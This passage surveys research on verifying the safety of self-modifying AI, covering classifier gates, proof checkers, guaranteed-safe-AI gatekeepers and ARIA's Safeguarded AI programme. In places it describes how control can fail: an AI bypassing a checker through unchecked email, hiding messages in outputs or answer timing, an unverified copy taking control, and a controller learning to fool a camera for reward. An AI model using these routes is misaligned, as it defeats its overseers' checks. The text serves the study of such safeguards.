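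Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that the safety of advanced AI becomes decidable if its designs are finite and always halt. He replies with Trakhtenbrot's theorem from 1950, which implies that no program can list exactly the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof encodes a program's run as a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program halts. We can still check any one finite design, but there is no general method for checking all the finite designs that a system might turn into. A gate can check each design when the system proposes it, so it doesn't need to check them all in advance.

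The amount of computation each check requires is a more serious difficulty. Even a sensor with only two possible readings can produce about 10³⁰ sequences over 100 steps. A gate that can't simulate them all has to rely on a proof that covers many sequences at once, or on a sample.

Limited tests also create a danger that doesn't involve self-reference. Suppose a gate scores programs on ten tasks with a time limit. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly, so its score is 0. Each new version solves one of the slow tasks quickly and gets another one wrong. After three rounds, the program solves three tasks quickly and four slowly, and fails at three. Its score has risen from 0 to 3, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to seven. After five rounds, it solves five tasks quickly and fails at the other five.

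In this case the theorem does limit safety, because the gate accepts changes that make the system worse. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the tests now and then with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. A gate could prevent that loss by requiring a proof that the new version solves everything the old one did, however slowly.

### Risks that add up

Most gates in practice make occasional mistakes in both directions. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can let a system change forever while keeping the total risk limited. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts a change if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

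- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, so the total risk is limited.
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite, so the gate never practically shuts down.

If δₙ stays at 1% and unsafe proposals keep coming, the gate will almost certainly accept one eventually. If δₙ instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum of these values is finite. Assuming the errors are independent, the gate then has a 50% chance of never accepting an unsafe change, even if every proposal is unsafe.

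Scrivens proves that the two conditions often conflict when a gate classifies changes by a few measurements. The main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so a gate that accepts some safe changes must also have a chance of accepting unsafe ones. If the two groups also meet a technical condition on how much they differ, then

aₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose δₙ shrinks like 1/n² and the inequality holds with β = 0.6. Then aₙ can't shrink more slowly than 1/n^1.2, and the sum of these terms is finite. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept only a limited number on average, however long it ran.

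Scrivens acknowledges that this impossibility is not general. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, for example like 1/(n × (ln n)²), its sum is still finite, but the best possible classifier may meet both conditions.

Scrivens therefore also calculates what a classifier can achieve in a limited number of steps. In one example, the gate's measurements amount to a single number, which is normally distributed for both safe and unsafe changes, with averages one standard deviation apart. If the gate may accept only one in a million unsafe changes on average, it can accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 in a million for a gate that verifies changes, assuming that such a gate accepts half of the safe ones.

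These figures depend heavily on how good the measurements are. If the averages are five standard deviations apart, the classifier can accept at most about 600,000 safe changes by the same formula. But Scrivens reports separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three physical systems, where the limit is fewer than two.

The gate that verifies starts with a controller that someone has already proved safe with some margin. Suppose the level never rises above 9 litres in any scenario the proof covers, and changing the controller's settings by a distance d changes the level by at most 2d litres. Any change with d below 0.5 then keeps the level below 10 litres, so the gate can accept all of these changes without ever accepting an unsafe one.

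A classifier that measured the distance d would also escape the theorem, although Scrivens presents the result as a strict separation between classifying and verifying. No unsafe change has a d below 0.5, so the overlap assumption fails for that measurement. Escaping the theorem seems to depend on whether the gate can use a region known to contain only safe changes, and a proof is a good way to establish one.

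The second condition is also weaker than "unbounded" improvement. It counts every safe change the gate accepts, whether or not it improves anything, and all these changes stay close to the original controller. To move further from that controller, someone has to verify a new starting point.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, an early language model, with 147,456 adjustable settings. A change counted as "safe" only in the sense that the model's error in predicting text stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the region were safe, but so were 92 of 100 outside it. The factor corresponding to the 2 in the tank example was an estimate with a safety margin, not a proven limit. For a model with about seven billion parameters, the formula Scrivens derives for this factor allows only about two training steps.

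### Who checks the checker?

A gate that relies on proofs needs a correct proof checker. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that the checker must itself be verified, as must whatever verifies it, and so on without end. More checks bring us closer to certainty but never all the way. Having the checker verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty checker might approve itself. Yampolskiy calls this limit unverifiability and considers self-improving software a particular challenge.

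Yampolskiy adds that a safety proof applies only to particular code, so people have to redo it after every change, although this may be easier when the change is small. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar view from the researcher Jilk, who holds that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to a set of rules.

Every proof faces the endless series of verifiers, even a proof about a program that never changes. For a self-modifying system, the question is how much doubt each change adds. If the system makes a million changes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. But if a single checker approves all the changes and has a 1% chance of containing a bug, the chance that this bug ever lets through a bad change is at most 1%, no matter how many changes there are.

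Milawa's ten switches have this advantage because they all rely on the first checker and the program around it. If the human designers have proved a theorem about the gate, they also don't have to write a new safety proof for every new version. Hardware faults can still accumulate, and so can bugs that no proved requirement covers. Yampolskiy compares the buildup of such bugs to the accumulation of mutations in living things.

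Gumbau Mezquita makes a related argument that an AI able to audit a general AI must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and the series never ends. But this doesn't follow if the audited system has to supply a proof. Milawa's first checker, for example, can check proofs it could never have found.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time applied to the rule that turns one version into the next. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

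The tank controllers with the fixed last line are a counterexample, at least for a simple requirement. Their behavior can keep changing in countless ways, and the level still never exceeds 10. If a system must be free to delete that line to count as general, then the definition of "general" already rules out the guarantee, and the theorem adds little.

### Can a program protect its own safety rule?

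If a safety rule is part of a program's own source code, the program may be able to delete it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no such rule is guaranteed to survive unconditionally.

The theorems concern a program that contains a complete description of itself. At each step, it reads its own source, simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result, and writes its successor. Its source includes both the evaluator and the modifier, which writes the new code. A path from one program to another is "viable" if every program before the last still works this way.

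Replacing the core that carries out these steps is the hardest part, because a program that overwrites the instruction it is currently executing may break. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid this with three steps:

1. The program stores the new core in a part of its memory where it doesn't run yet.
2. It changes the pointer that determines where execution starts, so the new core takes over.
3. The new core overwrites the old one.

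According to the 2026 impossibility theorems, every region of the program can be rewritten along some viable path, including any safety rule and the evaluator meant to protect it. Unconditional protection would therefore require a boundary outside the program, such as hardware or an institution.

However, the proof shows only that some choice of evaluator and modifier would rewrite the rule, not that a given program ever will. By Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's definition, the evaluator and modifier stored in a program determine its successor, so without outside input each program has only one path. To reach every possible program, the proof substitutes an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order.

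For example, suppose a tank controller's modifier only ever changes a comment in the code. The controller's ten-litre limit is in rewritable memory, but we can easily prove that it will never change. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang partly acknowledge this when they say that a real evaluator restricts which paths the system takes, though not what is reachable in principle.

The corollary still makes the useful point that only the program's own decisions protect a rule in rewritable memory, so the rule lasts only if every evaluator along the way preserves it. The records that one of Eurisko's heuristics tampered with had the same weakness. A rule in read-only memory, or in a fixed verifier outside the system, doesn't depend on the program's decisions in this way.

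Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also call human oversight a "structural necessity" for systems that can fully model and rewrite themselves. But their corollary requires only a boundary that the program can't rewrite, which a chip could provide.

### Which system does the guarantee cover?

A guarantee about a system must also specify which later systems it covers. Yampolskiy asks what "self" refers to when a program has replaced most of its code, and suggests that such a program is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that the problem is worse if the system also changes the tests it uses to recognize itself.

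Perrier represents the system by three operations. U updates it, D applies the tests that distinguish its features, and R produces its description of itself. Suppose the water level is 6 and the controller calls any level above 5 "high". An update then raises this threshold to 7. If the controller describes the level before the update, it records the level as high, but if it updates first, it records the same level as normal. The order matters, so UD and DU are different.

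Perrier proves that if R is built from D, this difference generally carries over to R, though the terms cancel in special cases. The system's new description of itself then doesn't match an updated version of the old one. Perrier concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to something the update doesn't change. For ordinary software, version control and deployment records serve this purpose. Perrier says the Gödel machine also has such a fixed background, but Schmidhuber allows it to replace even its axioms and proof searcher.

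The mathematics doesn't rule out a stable identity. Perrier proves that any feature preserved by both the update and the tests must meet one further condition, and acknowledges that some features may meet it. The size of the tank, for example, stays the same whatever threshold the controller uses. Perrier also leaves out systems that identify their features without such tests, such as by fixed references.

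Many guarantees don't depend on whether the controller is still the same system after it changes. For example, "the level in this tank never exceeds 10" is a claim about the tank, and a theorem about a gate covers whatever code the gate installs. But if the system can copy itself and a copy takes control of a second tank without passing through the gate, the theorem doesn't cover that copy, even if its code is identical to the code running the first tank.

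## Guaranteed safe AI: a fixed verifier outside the system

A program that can rewrite all its own code may also delete its safety rule, which is the point of the 2026 corollary about rules stored inside a program. One response is to let the system reason in any way and check only its outputs, with a small program it can't modify. The checker's logic stays the same even when the system replaces its own.

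### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from ordinary software, where a computer often has to run a program from an untrusted source. A digital signature shows only who supplied the program, and even a trusted supplier can make mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) requires the supplier to attach a proof that the program is safe, which the receiving computer checks before running the program.

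The receiver first publishes a safety policy, which states what a program may do and what must be true when it starts and finishes. Suppose the owner of a ten-litre water tank accepts control code from anyone. The code reads the level x and sets the flow f for the next second, and the policy is:

- At the start, x is between 0 and 10.
- At the end, f is between −1 and 10 − x.

A supplier sends one line of code, which sets f to (10 − x)/2.

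1. The owner's computer combines the code and the policy into one sentence, called the verification condition. It works backward from the end, replacing f in the final requirement with the value the code gives it. The result is "if x is between 0 and 10, then (10 − x)/2 is between −1 and 10 − x".
2. The supplier has worked out the same sentence and attached a proof of it. Since x is at most 10, 10 − x isn't negative, so half of it is at least 0 and at most 10 − x.
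3. The owner's checker goes through the proof line by line. If the proof is valid and ends in the right sentence, the computer installs the code and can run it any number of times without checking it again.

Because the owner's computer works out the sentence itself, a supplier can't get code accepted with a valid proof of something irrelevant.

Suppose somebody intercepts the code and changes "divided by 2" to "times 2". The new condition requires 2(10 − x) to be at most 10 − x, which is false when x is 5, so it has no proof in a sound logic and the checker rejects the code. Changing "divided by 2" to "divided by 3" would be harmless, and the old proof might still work. Necula points out that code is still safe after any tampering that gets past the checker.

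The proof guarantees the final requirement only if the code finishes, so the owner also needs a timer that closes the inlet if it doesn't.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had already applied the method to programs that run inside an operating-system kernel. In the early versions, the checker's logic included the rules for reasoning about a particular programming language. Appel and Felty built only a general higher-order logic into the checker. A supplier with a new language proves the rules for that language as lemmas and then uses them in the safety proof. Suppliers can therefore use their own methods of reasoning, as long as they can prove those methods sound in the fixed logic. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system of this kind in which the logic, the definition of safety and the checker total less than 2,700 lines of code.

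### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the same approach to AI systems that act in the world. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts:

- A world model gives the possible next states and observations for every state and action, with their probabilities. Where nobody knows the right probabilities, it can include a whole set of possibilities.
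- A safety specification gives each way of acting a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the tank never overflows.
- A verifier calculates this number, or a limit that the number can't cross.

The system may operate only if the result falls in a permitted range. It doesn't matter how developers produced the AI or whether anyone understands it. If the verifier relies on formal proofs, people don't have to understand those either, because a few hundred lines of code can check them.

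The world model can predict a range of outcomes instead of an exact one. Suppose the tank's inlet valve may leak up to 0.2 litres per second. The level then rises at some rate between f and f + 0.2, and the verifier must check every rate in that range. It rejects code that sets f to 10 − x but accepts code that sets f to 9.8 − x, which is safe for any leak within that limit.

The model may still be wrong, for example because the valve leaks more than it assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, code proved safe for n steps is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-second steps and an ε of one in ten million, this lower bound is 99.1% for a day but only about 4% for a year. They suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues. But a second proof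 from the same model wouldn't reduce this risk, so someone would also have to check the model against what has happened since the last approval.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that building provably safe systems is the only way to guarantee control over a very capable AI. They would let the AI write programs and safety proofs "but not the proof-checker". They give a 300-line program that can check any proof in ZFC as an example of a suitable checker. Computers, drones and DNA synthesizers would contain hardware that acts only when given a valid proof and erases its cryptographic keys if someone tampers with it.

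Tegmark and Omohundro's main argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. The completeness theorem states that any sentence true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how.

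This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. Listing every state the machine can reach would either prove that it is safe or reveal a violation. But a machine with 1,000 bits of memory can have about 10³⁰¹ states, so the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the machine has a flaw.

Tegmark and Omohundro also point out that people without a proof have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can fake. This is a good reason to prefer proofs, but people also need evidence that the world model is right, and an adversary could fake that evidence too.

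### What survives a change of logic

Omohundro describes the arrangement in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). The AI can run any computation, but it must supply a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" checks the proof before the solution can affect the world.

Suppose the tank's AI adopts new axioms or a new proof checker of its own. The owner's guarantee is that every flow setting that reaches the valve has been proved, in the owner's logic, to keep the level at or below 10 in the owner's world model. This guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's logic, so it still holds. Even if the AI adopts the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the worst it can do is waste time on proposals that the owner's checker rejects.

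The AI also never has to prove that its own reasoning or its successor's is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The owner still needs some other reason to trust the checker's logic. For a claim that something never happens, such as "the level never exceeds 10", it is enough that the logic is consistent and the world model is right.

This works only if the AI can't alter the checker, its axioms, the specification, the world model, or the connection between the checker and the valve. Every action must also go through the checker, because an AI that can send unchecked e-mail might ask a plumber to open the valve by hand.

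A solution can be correct and still carry a hidden message to the people who read it. Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A reader replied that the AI could still send signals through how long it takes to answer.

The owner may eventually want a better checker. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable meta-contracts", which are rules for changing other rules, enforced by secure hardware. A meta-contract might require a vote before anyone updates a specification. The checker could then be changed, but not by the AI alone. The voters would still need a way to tell whether the new logic is sound.

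### Good actions refused, bad actions accepted

The fixed checker limits how the AI can use what it learns. Suppose the AI discovers that the drain always removes half a litre per second more than the owner's model assumes. It could safely fill the tank faster, but the checker would reject the faster rate because the level would exceed 10 in the old model. The checker also rejects code that can be proved safe only with a stronger axiom the AI has adopted. If the AI's argument for safety uses a concept that the checker's language can't express, the AI can't even submit the proof.

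These refusals deprive the owner of some water but don't cause a flood. The world model's old ontology can be more dangerous. Suppose the owner installs a heater, and the old model, which has no variable for temperature, treats heating as an action that changes nothing. The checker then lets the AI heat 9.9 litres of cold water to 80 °C, and the water expands and overflows. The verifier avoids an ontological crisis by keeping its old concepts, but it can't detect dangers those concepts leave out.

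Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. A gate could also block any action that the model doesn't describe, such as using a new heater. But nobody can be sure they have thought of every relevant effect. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof based on current physics may lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely reliable in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. Their reply seems convincing for a water tank, but much less so for anything that depends on human behavior.

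### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects formal verification to provide guarantees about rough approximations of the world at best. Engineers used it on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that certain internal bugs wouldn't make the program fail, but they didn't prove anything about the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

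Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a conservative model can still support useful conclusions. For example, it may be enough to prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value. A guarantee can also be a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which need not be zero.

Biology is a harder test of this approach. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers that can't produce dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

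Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Ammann concedes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It also wouldn't cover harmful DNA that someone inserts directly into a cell, a danger Dickson mentions.

Omohundro suggests avoiding the need to predict whether a sequence is harmful. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesizer would make only those. Proving that a machine follows a list is much more realistic than proving that a sequence is harmless, but the guarantee then depends on the board's judgment.

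Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Ammann's answer is to combine proofs with cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. This could link a proof to a particular device, though people would still have to trust its manufacturer.

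Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with world models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples, while people review the result. AI agents have since become much better at formal proofs, as the six-week transfer of CompCert's core to Lean shows, but that project began with a specification that people had already written.

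A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if the model turns out to be wrong. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right. One critic, whom the organizers had offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, called monitoring an excellent idea but went too far in calling it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

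But a monitor may react too late. Suppose the model allows for leaks of up to 0.2 litres per second, but the valve leaks 0.5. At a level of 6, the AI sets the flow to 3.8, and a second later the level is 10.3. The tank has already overflowed by the time the monitor gets a reading that shows the error. If the specification had required the level to stay at or below 9, the flow would have been at most 2.8 and the level would have reached at most 9.3. The backup controller could then have drained the tank before it overflowed.

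Ammann describes a more general version of this safety margin, in which the verifier lets the advanced controller continue only while the backup could still return the system to safety. But this too depends on the world model, because the verifier needs it to determine which states the backup can recover from.

Ammann doesn't consider the approach suitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Dickson's objection therefore still largely holds for threats like misinformation.

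### Verifiers that become outdated

A valid proof remains valid, but the world model, sensors and any learned parts of the specification can become outdated. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example based on testing rather than proof. An autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, so its makers estimate that failures are rare. Other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate may no longer hold. Similarly, a proof that assumed the old driving style might no longer apply to real traffic.

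The system being judged can also change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from their own attempts. Sensors, people or learned detectors determine whether each attempt succeeded. Even an automatic check of the robot's grip can be wrong because it doesn't sense everything relevant, and the robot may then learn from the error and repeat the faulty action.

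Some systems also save programs that judge later attempts. Luo and colleagues warn that what a robot retains may lose its value when the robot's behavior or hardware changes. Grippers wear out and sensors lose their calibration, so a check that once worked may later be wrong.

Suppose a camera measures the level in the tank, and its makers tested it with a controller that fills the tank slowly. A new controller fills it so fast that foam hides the surface, and the camera reports 9 litres when the level is 10.5. The proof checker still works correctly, but it receives a false reading. If the controller learns by trial and error and earns a reward for each litre it adds without triggering an alarm, it may learn to produce foam. Dalrymple and colleagues warn more generally that a measure that normally tracks safety can stop doing so once a system optimizes for it.

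The owner could limit the flow to speeds at which someone has tested the camera. The AI would then need new tests before it could fill the tank faster, even if its new method was safe.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA planned to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

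ARIA has since changed the programme's direction. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which made building better tools more useful than training specialized AI systems to use them. ARIA canceled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools for modeling and verification. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had worked on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

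Ammann now directs the programme. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using many AI agents to produce formally verified software and, later, control systems. ARIA is accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will try to break each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

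Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann argues for verified software because secure infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. That would help even if an AI ignored every gatekeeper, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AI itself behaves safely.

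The programme still relies on a fixed, trusted checker. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA is funding work on a common base language that can express many kinds of model, from electronic circuits to random processes. With such a language, a verifier could adopt a world model that includes temperature without changing its logic, but someone would still have to define the tank's level in the new model and confirm the definition is right.
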